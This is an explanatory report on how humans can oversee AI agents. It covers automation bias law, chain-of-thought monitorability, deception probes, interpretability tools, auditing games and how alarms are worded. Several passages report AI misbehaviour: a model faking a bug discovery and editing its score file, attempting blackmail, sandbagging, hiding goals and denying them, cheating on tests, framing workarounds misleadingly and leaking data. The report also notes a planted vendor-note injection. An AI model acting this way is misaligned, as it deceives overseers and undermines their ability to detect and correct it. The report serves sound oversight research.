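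Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's division of duties between providers and deployers doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, but a provider controls the interface and the instructions, not the reviewer's workload, fatigue or training. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should share the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias, as far as they control its causes, and find it plausible to read Article 26 that way.

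Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. The evidence that warnings work is mixed, so this concern is reasonable. They argue that Article 14 should require measures that actually reduce the bias, because it demands effective oversight. But a provider could meet such a standard by making reviewers reject too much, which would harm the deployer and the people affected by its decisions rather than the provider.

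Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. A screen could therefore carry a clear warning about over-reliance while the agent's wording still determines the outcome. The general requirement for effective oversight might cover framing, but a provider working through the article point by point would find no mention of it.

Enforcement will be difficult too. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad approval doesn't show that a reviewer was biased. Often nobody can say for certain what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider expects women's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of men's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 per cent, but a reviewer might reasonably doubt that such small numbers show unfairness. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions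 of review, including time stamps that could reveal hurried decisions.

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives practical advice rather than a legal interpretation, and recommends both training reviewers and changing how they decide. Training should cover the system's limits, examples of its failures and how to override it. The interface should give people enough time to react and avoid details, even colours, that encourage hasty acceptance. For critical decisions, a second person should check the first person's decision.

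EDPS also shows how an organisation can make both remedies ineffective. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to overrule it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A better interface or more training would have done little to help advisers who were forbidden to overrule the algorithm.

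Even if an employer meets its duties under the AI Act, its decisions may not legally count as human. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts fully automated decisions about people. In a credit scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision had relied decisively on the automated one, even if a person could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still count as automated when the reviewer has been made aware of automation bias. If a reviewer approves whatever the agent recommends about job applicants, her approval may not change the decision's legal status.

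## What can a model's internals tell a reviewer?

A server's record can show the office manager what an agent did, but not what the model had worked out when it wrote its request. Suppose the agent lists the files in the old backups, the list includes the year's accounts, and the agent then writes "I found no accounting records." The record would prove the claim false, but it wouldn't show whether the model had overlooked the accounts or was hiding them. The difference matters because an agent that hides one thing may hide others.

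A model's internals are its learned weights and the numerical activity they produce as the model runs. They could help because the agent doesn't write them for the reviewer. In controlled tests, researchers can now use them to detect many lies. But a detector that works in one setting can fail in another, and most of its alarms will be false if lies are rare.

Only whoever runs the model can read its internals. A company that rents an agent usually sees just the text, so it would have to rely on the vendor's readings. It could take its own readings if it ran an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

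### The chain of thought is also text

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model generates this text in the same way as the approval request, so it is not a direct view of the internals. A chain of thought is unfaithful if it misrepresents what led to the answer.

Researchers often test for this by planting a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets it again with an added line in which a Stanford professor supposedly favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and a simple test checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

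*Lie to Me* (2026) ran hint tests on reasoning models from several families. One automated judge rated 69.7 per cent of the chains of thought faithful, while another method gave 82.6 per cent, so the result depends heavily on how faithfulness is judged. The study found a much larger gap between how often models acknowledged the hint in their chains of thought and how often they did so in their answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, acknowledged it in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Those rates come from keyword matching and are approximate, but the gap means that a reviewer who sees only the agent's final message could miss an influence that its chain of thought states.

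*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to a good argument, which the model then reports accurately. This is a fair criticism of tests that count mentions of the hint, although the study used models far smaller than those behind current agents.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour from the information it has. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that monitorability "has decreased" compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

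In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performed a task, and a second model answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether it had cheated on a coding problem. The second model received Astra's chain of thought, its actions, or both. OpenAI then compared the answers with labels from a separate grader.

When Astra had not been asked to evade monitoring, it was generally harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, both when the monitor saw only the chain of thought and when it saw everything. When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, most of the drop came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of which were nearly empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but on some health questions its chain of thought still gave a seemingly independent reason for an answer influenced by a change the researchers had planted.

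Astra was easier to monitor from its actions alone, though not always for reassuring reasons. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the figures less skilfully.

Framing can also affect a monitor that relies on an agent's chain of thought, just as it can affect a reviewer who relies on the agent's request. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, Astra often described a workaround as normal code organisation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described getting around a constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this necessarily deliberate, but it could still mislead a monitor.

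OpenAI also measured how well models can control their chains of thought when told to, for instance by writing only in lowercase. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, Astra was told not to reason about a trivia question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

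The trivia question probably needed no written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can use unrelated text to hide the reasoning that a harder task requires, so the chain of thought should remain more useful for tasks that require written reasoning. However, Astra can now do a much wider range of tasks without writing out its reasoning.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, although it had little reason to exaggerate an unfavourable result. The system card's outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, examined Astra's behaviour but didn't repeat the monitorability tests.

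The cause of the decline is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that passes its internal activity through some layers repeatedly. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

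### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception, from a model's internal activity. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, h. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. To train the probe, researchers run the model on transcripts they have labelled honest or dishonest and record h. They then adjust w and b, but not the model, until the scores separate the two groups as well as possible. The probe can then score new text with little extra computation, because the model has already computed h.

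Someone has to decide what counts as a lie. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) looked for statements that the model "believes" to be false. They counted a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if training instilled it.

Their training set contains 163,016 transcripts, nearly all built around the first kind of evidence. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. To monitor an agent, the researchers insert a similar question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They score the inserted answers "Yes" and "No" separately and use the difference between the two scores, which removes some of the bias that comes from the context.

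### Tests on sabotage and concealed knowledge

Hollinsworth and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested their probes on agents that had secret instructions to complete a harmful side task during ordinary work. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of such tasks, their best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7 per cent, which is how often it scored a randomly chosen sabotaging step above a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The best text monitor that read the agent's actions reached 97.7 per cent.

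The probes had a clearer advantage when the researchers allowed each detector false alarms on 1 per cent of innocent steps. For the largest Qwen model, the best probe's detection rate for sabotaging steps was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor built on another large model, Kimi K3. But the text monitors didn't have access to the chain of thought, and that access improved detection considerably in OpenAI's tests. The comparison therefore shows that probes can beat monitors limited to actions, but not that they beat every text monitor.

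The probes also detected knowledge a model was concealing. Some models developed in China answer the same politically sensitive question truthfully on some attempts and falsely on others. Every type of probe separated the clearest true and false answers with an AUROC of at least 98 per cent on all but the smallest model.

Results varied more for eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probe's AUROC was between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent for five models, 81 and 83 per cent for two, and 63 per cent for the last. Its median was 90.8 per cent, against 91.3 for a much simpler measure. That measure compared the model's probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No" when asked if it had been truthful. It isn't clear that reading the internals added anything on this task.

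Seven of those eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, who had reported in June 2026 that probes were ineffective on them. The two teams reached nearly opposite conclusions within months. FAR.AI has released its data and probes, so outsiders can check its October results.

### When a lie detector tracks something else

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, carried out an outside test of eight earlier probes, including some from 2025. They collected true answers from models acting as ordinary assistants, and false answers from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther. Most of the probes separated the two well.

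However, the character's instructions appeared only with the false answers, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role-play. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the same character instructions. In another test, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which follows the rule but is wrong. The table shows AUROC for four of the earlier probes and the team's own, all on Llama 3.3 70B.

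| Probe | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, honesty instructions (2025) | 86.2% | 43.8% | 17.0% |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, role-play (2025) | 94.1% | 81.9% | 39.3% |
| Cundy and Gleave (2025) | 90.6% | 90.1% | 3.2% |
| Cooney and colleagues (2026) | 90.1% | 32.8% | 14.1% |
| von Klinski and colleagues (2026) | 98.0% | 97.6% | 100.0% |

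A value below 50 per cent means the probe usually rated the true answer as the more dishonest one. In the last column, the earlier probes seem to have treated disobedience as lying. Such a probe could miss an agent that follows malicious instructions in a vendor's note, and could flag one that honestly refuses an order.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues judge every answer against the answers the model gives as an ordinary assistant, so a flat-earther character lies whenever it calls the Earth flat. A probe that tracks the character's view may be detecting something real, but not lying in this sense. Hollinsworth and colleagues met the same problem with a model that secretly promoted a cloud provider, but only to business customers. Their probe caught 94 per cent of its denials to those customers and 2 per cent of its denials to free users.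 They suggest that the model may not, in a sense, believe it has the goal when it is talking to free users, but a reviewer would get a false answer whether or not it does.

Training probes on more varied data can help. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes trained on a narrow range of text were fragile, but that training on several styles raised their average AUROC to about 98 per cent on styles outside the training data. The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues did well partly because they designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Designing data this way works only for confusions that someone has thought of. On another model, the probe from Cooney and colleagues scored almost perfectly on all the tests for known confusions, but its AUROC was only 17.1 per cent when true and false answers followed the same character instructions.

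Even a probe that passes every such test may not stay reliable, because training a model against a detector can weaken the detector.

### Why only about one alarm in 11 may be correct

AUROC doesn't depend on how common deception is, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is deceptive, and that a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive actions and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest ones. Then

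P(deceptive | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087

Of 100,000 actions, 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest actions, so only about 1 in 11 flagged actions is deceptive.

Catching every deceptive action would barely change the proportion of alarms that are correct, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to nearly half. A buyer should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary work before asking how many deceptive actions the probe catches.

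An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. An action that sets it off has an 8.7 per cent chance of being deceptive, up from 0.1 per cent before the alarm, which justifies a closer look. The office manager, who gets forty requests a week, would see about 23 alarms a year, two of them correct, and could investigate them all. A vendor whose agents take a million actions a day would get nearly 11,000 alarms a day and would need software to sort them.

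False alarms also accumulate over long tasks. If the probe has a 1 per cent false alarm rate, checks each of an agent's 50 steps and makes independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in an honest task is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. Errors within a task probably aren't independent, which would lower that figure. But Hollinsworth and colleagues had trouble with false alarms in long tasks until they asked the agent a more specific question, and they name false alarms as a possible obstacle to real use.

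### How researchers find and label features

A probe looks only for what its developers chose in advance. Sparse dictionary learning instead searches the internal activity for recurring patterns, called features, without labels. It approximates each list of numbers as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a feature, each a is how active that feature is, and most of the a's are zero. A person or another model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, such as "concealment".

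A feature's label is a guess based on passages that activate it, and it may not match what the feature does elsewhere. A feature labelled "concealment" might also respond when an agent reads a company's policy on fraud. To find out whether the feature affects behaviour, researchers have to strengthen or suppress it and see what changes. The same caution applies to probes, which can detect information that the model contains but doesn't use.

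### Words that a model could say but doesn't

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that comes with its own labels. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words a model's internal activity disposes it to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in activity affects the model's final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. They call this average J. The lens then calculates

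word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's table for turning final-layer activity into words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts them into shares that sum to one. The output is a ranked list of words, many of which never appear in the model's text.

Gurnee and colleagues claim that these representations form a small "workspace", which the model can report on, control when instructed and use for reasoning, and that most of the model's processing happens outside it. They compare the workspace to an influential theory of how information becomes conscious in the brain, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

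In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it. When they replaced the internal representation of soccer with that of rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They then split each concept's representation into the part inside the workspace and the rest. Swapping the workspace part, which made up only about 6 or 7 per cent of the representation's variance, put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

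The method also revealed things that agents didn't disclose. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" and "fake" before any such word appeared in the model's text. In another case, the model raised its performance score by editing the score file, and the lens showed "manipulation".

Single words can be ambiguous, though. "Fake" also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read false search results that an auditor had planted, and when Sonnet 4.5 read an invented blackmail scenario. In the bug case the word referred to something the model was about to fake, while in the other two it referred to something someone else had faked. The lens lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some of its lists make no sense even to the researchers.

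The researchers did show that some of these words affect behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs of the scenario, but in 13 after they suppressed "fake", "fictional" and other words linked to recognising a test. But case studies can't show how often the lens would produce suspicious words during ordinary work.

Anthropic developed the method and tested it on its own models. It invited outside experts to respond and introduces them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the work with an Anthropic researcher while the report was still changing. Their scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication. Outsiders can examine the lens's output for some open models on the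 website Neuronpedia.

### A slanted request may contain no lie

Hollinsworth and colleagues state that their probes aren't meant to detect deceptive intent or statements that are misleading but true. Both original descriptions of the backup deletion are true, so a perfect lie detector would not flag "Free up 400 GB of storage", even if a reviewer approved the deletion under that wording and would not have approved it under the other.

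The Jacobian lens can reveal more than lies, so it might show that a model was choosing its words to win approval. It is less likely to help if training has made reassuring language a habit. Gurnee and colleagues warn that automatic processing can bypass the workspace, and that well-practised misaligned behaviour might do so too. A persuasive style that an agent learned from thousands of past approvals could be an example.

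## Where do training and scaffolds fall short when internals can be inspected?

The office manager sees a reading of the model's internals the same way she sees the agent's request, on a screen and in words that somebody chose. Training can teach her what the reading means, and a good screen can make it harder to misread. But data scientists have trusted interpretability tools whose charts they couldn't explain, and whoever designs a display of internals can slant it as easily as an approval request. Even a correct reading describes only the model, so she still has to decide whether the company should lose its backups.

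### Experts who trusted charts they couldn't explain

Two sets of human studies from before today's language models show the problem. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted people's incomes and one of two popular tools that chart how much each input contributes to a prediction. The exercise contained six common problems. For example, the researchers had changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. One participant looked at the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants spotted 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

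The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with scrambled labels, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. They had less confidence in the model but rated it no less ready for use. Everyone had access to a tutorial, yet no more than 5.6 per cent could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant.

People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But that analysis was exploratory, and one participant with four years' experience saw no red flags in the scrambled charts. Kaur et al. (2024) report that several other studies also found people misusing and over-trusting such tools.

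*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested whether seeing inside a model helps people catch its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula. In the first experiment, the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

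The researchers suspected information overload, and two later experiments supported this. People who gave their own estimates before seeing the formula corrected its mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments had. When the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. An approval screen could also record the reviewer's first answer before showing any reading of the agent's internals, and point out what is unusual about the request.

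These models were all far simpler than a language model, and their charts showed the calculation correctly unless the researchers had tampered with them. A probe's score is less certain, so we have little reason to expect people to handle it better.

### Separating expertise from access

In an auditing game, one team hides something in a model and another team looks for it. In a prominent game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of the four human teams found the hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how the model was rewarded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Skilled people can evidently succeed at this, but results from four teams can't show how much of their success came from skill and how much from what they could inspect.

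*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports a much less encouraging result from a game run at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A team of three or four specialists received five models, two of which were sandbagging, and had 160 person-hours to identify them. The specialists could read the models' answers, try different prompts and run deception probes. They classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging.

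The probes pointed to one real sandbagger, but harmless quirks that the opposing team had trained into the models also set them off, and the specialists struggled to tell which readings to trust. In a second phase, the same specialists, who hadn't learned their score, could also train the models. They classified two of the five correctly. This comes close to testing the effect of access with expertise held constant, but one more correct answer could easily be due to luck or another 80 hours of work.

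Human games are hard to repeat because players can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which had another model write many varied prompts and didn't read any internals, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that used internals raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models trained more thoroughly not to confess.

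Sheshadri and colleagues call part of the problem a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool finds relevant evidence but the auditor fails to use it. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A tool showed internal activity related to competitive programming, but the auditor then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A person or a stronger model might have done better. Practice on known cases seems a sensible remedy, since the auditor had the clue but lacked a good guess about what it meant.

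Researchers had planted all these behaviours, which may have made them easier to see in the internals. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, a model gave the wrong output for a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters. An AI predictor judged from a transcript whether such a change would alter the model's behaviour. Three tools that read internals didn't improve its predictions, and this held for predictors from three companies. Some of the researchers had helped to build the tools, so they had little reason to want this result.

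These last two studies hold the auditor constant and vary the tools, and they suggest that access to internals adds little on average. The survey of data scientists roughly held the tools constant and varied the people, and it suggests that experience helps people read what they are given. Neither approach shows whether experts gain more from internals than novices do. To find out, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained reviewers, giving internal readings to only some of each group. The tools may also improve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, predicts that models should find it difficult to hide deception from a capable AI auditor with many tools, although it reports no clear gains from current ones.

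### How framing returns through the display

Somebody has to reduce thousands of numbers to a line that the office manager can read. That person decides which readings to show, what to call them, how high a score must be to trigger an alarm, and how to sum up the result. Each choice can change the manager's answer even if the model's activity stays the same.

It matters which internal readings the reviewer sees, because a deception probe won't flag a request that is slanted but true. If the screen shows only that probe's result, with a green tick when the probe flags nothing, the reviewer may take the tick as a reason to approve.

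A feature's label is only a guess, so the choice of name matters. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that researchers score a label by how well a language model can use it to predict the feature's activity on new passages. Two labels could score equally well and still affect a reviewer differently. A feature that responds to missing information might reasonably be called "concealment" or "leaving out detail", but the office manager would be more likely to block a request marked "concealment".

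A label can also be too broad. In an example from *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring features, a user interested in superheroes found a promising feature. Further checks showed it responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules. A reviewer with forty requests a week won't run such checks. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) proposes describing features in a structured language instead of free prose, which could leave less room for loaded words.

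The same score can produce opposite messages, depending on the alarm threshold. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, the probe caught 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and also flagged 999 honest ones, so about 9 per cent of its alarms were correct. Suppose the vendor raises the threshold so that the probe catches 70 deceptive actions and flags 100 honest ones. About 41 per cent of the alarms are now correct. But 924 actions have scores between the two thresholds, and 25 of them, or 2.7 per cent, are deceptive. The office manager sees an alarm on these actions at the lower threshold and a green tick at the higher one.

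A summary can add a claim that the readings don't support. Karvonen and colleagues found that their tools' descriptions usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the model's behaviour, but almost never stated that one had caused the other. For one tool, an AI judge found an explicit statement of cause in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where changing the prompt altered the behaviour. If the screen shows "The agent requested this deletion to hide a mistake", the words "to hide" probably came from whoever wrote the summary.

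### Two ways to word the same alarm

With the original threshold, about 1 alarm in 11 is correct. The screen could report an alarm as "Deception detected" or as "10 of 11 such alarms are false". The probe's score is the same either way, but the first wording encourages the office manager to block the request and the second encourages her to ignore the alarm.

These messages don't meet the strict definition of a framing effect, because the first leaves out how often the alarm is wrong. That omission is easy to repair:

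> Deception detected. Of every 11 alarms like this, 1 is correct and 10 are false.

> Probably a false alarm. Of every 11 alarms like this, 10 are false and 1 is correct.

Both versions now give the same figures, but their headlines still lead readers toward opposite conclusions. A third version, which sounds by far the most alarming, could say that the request is 87 times as likely to be deceptive as an ordinary one. This is also true, because the alarm raises the chance from 0.1 to 8.7 per cent.

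A better message would name the action that the figures justify, such as "Check this request before deciding". If a wrong approval takes ten hours to repair, as assumed earlier, an 8.7 per cent chance of one means an average loss of 52 minutes. A check that takes less time is worth making if it reliably finds the problem and deceptive requests are also harmful. Checking is a better response than blocking every flagged request or dismissing every alarm.

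### Teaching reviewers to count alarms

Training could help reviewers see through such wording. Natural frequencies are counts from a single group, such as "95 of 100 deceptive actions and 999 of 99,900 honest ones set off the alarm". They make it easier to work out how likely a flagged action is to be deceptive, because the reviewer only has to compare 95 with 999. With percentages, she has to combine three separate rates.

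In 2001, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer tested a short computer course that taught people to turn probabilities into counts. They compared it with a course that taught people to put the probabilities into Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. People applied both lessons to new problems about equally well, but the course on counts produced a larger immediate improvement, and its effect lasted longer. Teaching people to use counts is therefore one of the more promising kinds of training for reviewers who handle alarms.

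Changing the format helps even without a course, but most attempts still fail. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found that people solved 24 per cent of such problems when they saw counts, compared with 4 per cent when they saw probabilities. Some people go wrong by converting the counts back into percentages.

For a familiar alarm, a scaffold is therefore simpler than a course, because the software can calculate and display the "1 in 11" figure. Training is more useful when that figure no longer applies. For example, if the agent moves to work in which it deceives ten times as often, almost half of the alarms will be correct. A reviewer who understands how "1 in 11" was calculated may notice that it is out of date.

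Neither remedy can provide the base rate. The figure of 1 deceptive action in 1,000 is an assumption, so the "1 in 11" calculated from it is also a guess, even though it looks like a measurement. To replace the assumption with an estimate, an organisation would have to investigate a sample of real requests, including some that raised no alarm.

### A reading of the model doesn't settle the approval

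Even a perfect probe, explained clearly to a well-trained reviewer, would answer a different question from the one in the approval request. The probe concerns whether the agent's account matches what the model represents. The reviewer has to decide whether the user authorised the action and whether its effects are acceptable. These questions can have different answers:

| | The user authorised the deletion | The user did not authorise it |
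|---|---|---|
| The account matches what the model represents | The agent deletes duplicate files, as the office manager asked | The agent deletes the only accounts, which the model represents as spare copies |
| The account misrepresents it | The agent deletes the duplicates she wanted gone, but falsely claims to have tested them first | The agent deletes accounts that the model represents as ones she wants to keep |

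A reviewer with a perfect deception detector could tell which row of this table a case falls in, but not which column, and authorisation depends on the column. The top right-hand case is the most dangerous for a reviewer who relies on the detector, because the agent destroys the accounts through an honest mistake, which the detector doesn't flag.

Even a probe that looked for authorisation directly would show, at best, that the model represents the action as authorised, not whether the user permitted it. In the invoice example, the agent followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a vendor's note, and the model may well have represented them as legitimate. Whether the user permitted the transfer depends on what she told the agent, which can be checked in her original instruction.

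An authorised action can still have unacceptable effects. The office manager might have told the agent to delete everything from before March, forgetting that some of the company's accounts exist only in those backups. The agent would be honest and obedient, but she should still stop it. To see why, she needs to know which files the server would lose and what the company must keep, and the model may not represent either.

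Better training in reading internals and a better display both help the reviewer understand the model. To judge the action, she still needs a screen like the consent ledger's, which shows the user's restriction and an independent record of the effects.

### When a mismatch should change the answer

Supporters of inspection can fairly reply that internals are useful even if they don't settle whether a request is authorised. Inspection can reveal a mismatch between the agent's account and the reasoning that produced the request, and reviewers often approve requests because they believe the account.

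In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea by training 720 small models to make decisions by hidden rules. Some models also learned to explain their rule honestly, some to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. In an illustrative scenario, low oversight, a lack of logging and the model's own high estimate of the risk determine whether it breaks a safety policy, but it falsely explains its decision by saying that the user was unauthorised and the request complex.

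In one test, AI predictors saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the model's explanations were honest, asking it for its reasons worked at least as well as any method that read its internals. When the explanations were false or missing, which is when a reviewer would most want internals to help, methods that measured how strongly each input affected the decision raised accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and several other methods gave no reliable benefit. The test used AI predictors rather than people, and much simpler rules than an agent is likely to follow.

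A mismatch should change an approval when the reviewer was relying on the claim and has no better way to check it. If the agent writes "I found no accounting records" and the server's own list shows some, the list is already enough reason to block the deletion, so a probe adds nothing to that decision. But if the agent writes, "I read all 300 files and none of them matters to the company," the log can show that it opened the files, but not how the model interpreted them. If the probe flags that sentence, the office manager should hold the deletion until someone has checked a sample of the files.

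Other mismatches needn't change the decision. The agent might say it chose the backups because they were the oldest, when it actually chose them because they were the largest. If the office manager has authorised the deletion and knows from the server's record that the company needs nothing in them, the agent's real reason doesn't affect what she loses.

Reviewers can also test a stated reason without reading internals. The vendor could run the agent on a simulated copy of the server in which the same large backups are recent. If the agent still picks them, their age probably wasn't the reason. Karvonen and colleagues used experiments like this to explain behaviour, at roughly one or two dollars per investigation. Tests on an agent would probably cost more because someone has to build the copy, so they suit repeated or irreversible actions better than a single routine request.

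The office manager can approve a harmless deletion and still report that the agent gave a false reason for it. The agent's next false claim may be about something she can't check.

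## How can an organisation test whether framing moves its approvals?

An organisation can give comparable reviewers the same requests described in two ways and compare how often they approve each version. The test needs a far larger number of harmful requests than most organisations receive, so they have to reuse old ones or plant fake ones. They also have to repeat the test, because one session can't show how people will review after six months.

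### A paired-description test

1. Collect past requests whose right answer the organisation now knows. An old approval isn't proof, since the reviewer may have been wrong. Someone has to compare what the action did, or would have done, with what the user had authorised and the organisation could accept.
2. Write two descriptions of each request, one that leads with the benefit and one that leads with the loss. Keep everything else on the screen the same.
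3. Have independent judges check the pairs. Each judge reads only one description of a request and lists what the agent would do, what it would affect and whether anyone could undo it. If the lists for the two descriptions differ, revise the pair or drop it.
4. Assign the descriptions at random. Each reviewer sees a request only once, gets about half her requests in each style, and never gets one she handled the first time.
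5. Calculate the framing shift separately for requests that reviewers should block and requests they should approve.

An average can hide shifts in opposite directions. If leading with the benefit raises approval of harmful deletions by 10 points and lowers approval of harmful payments by 10, the average across equal numbers of each does not change. The organisation should therefore also compare results by type of action.

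### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose the organisation wants to detect a rise in the unsafe approval rate from 30 to 40 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and wants an 80 per cent chance (the test's power) of detecting a real one of this size. The number of decisions it needs for each description is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

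Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level, 0.84 to 80 per cent power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. For a rise from 30 to 40 per cent, this gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 350. Detecting a rise half as large, from 30 to 35 per cent, requires about 1,370.

A small test that finds no framing effect is only weak evidence that there is none. If reviewers make 50 decisions under each description and approve 30 per cent under both, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in approval rates runs from about −18 to +18 percentage points.

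The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, but some reviewers approve more readily than others. If each reviewer sees only one description style, the organisation must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of decisions per reviewer and r is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. With 20 decisions per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so each style needs about 1,020 decisions from about 50 reviewers.

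Showing every reviewer both styles avoids most of this penalty, because a lenient reviewer is lenient under both. Some remains because wording affects some people more than others. The organisation also needs a variety of requests, because it would learn little about payments from 350 decisions about the same five deletions.

These figures count only decisions on harmful requests. The office manager gets forty requests a week, of which 2 per cent are harmful, so she would need about 17 years to receive 700 harmful ones in ordinary work. A company of that size would have to pool its test with other companies or rely on a test run elsewhere.

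### Defaults, training and screens in one experiment

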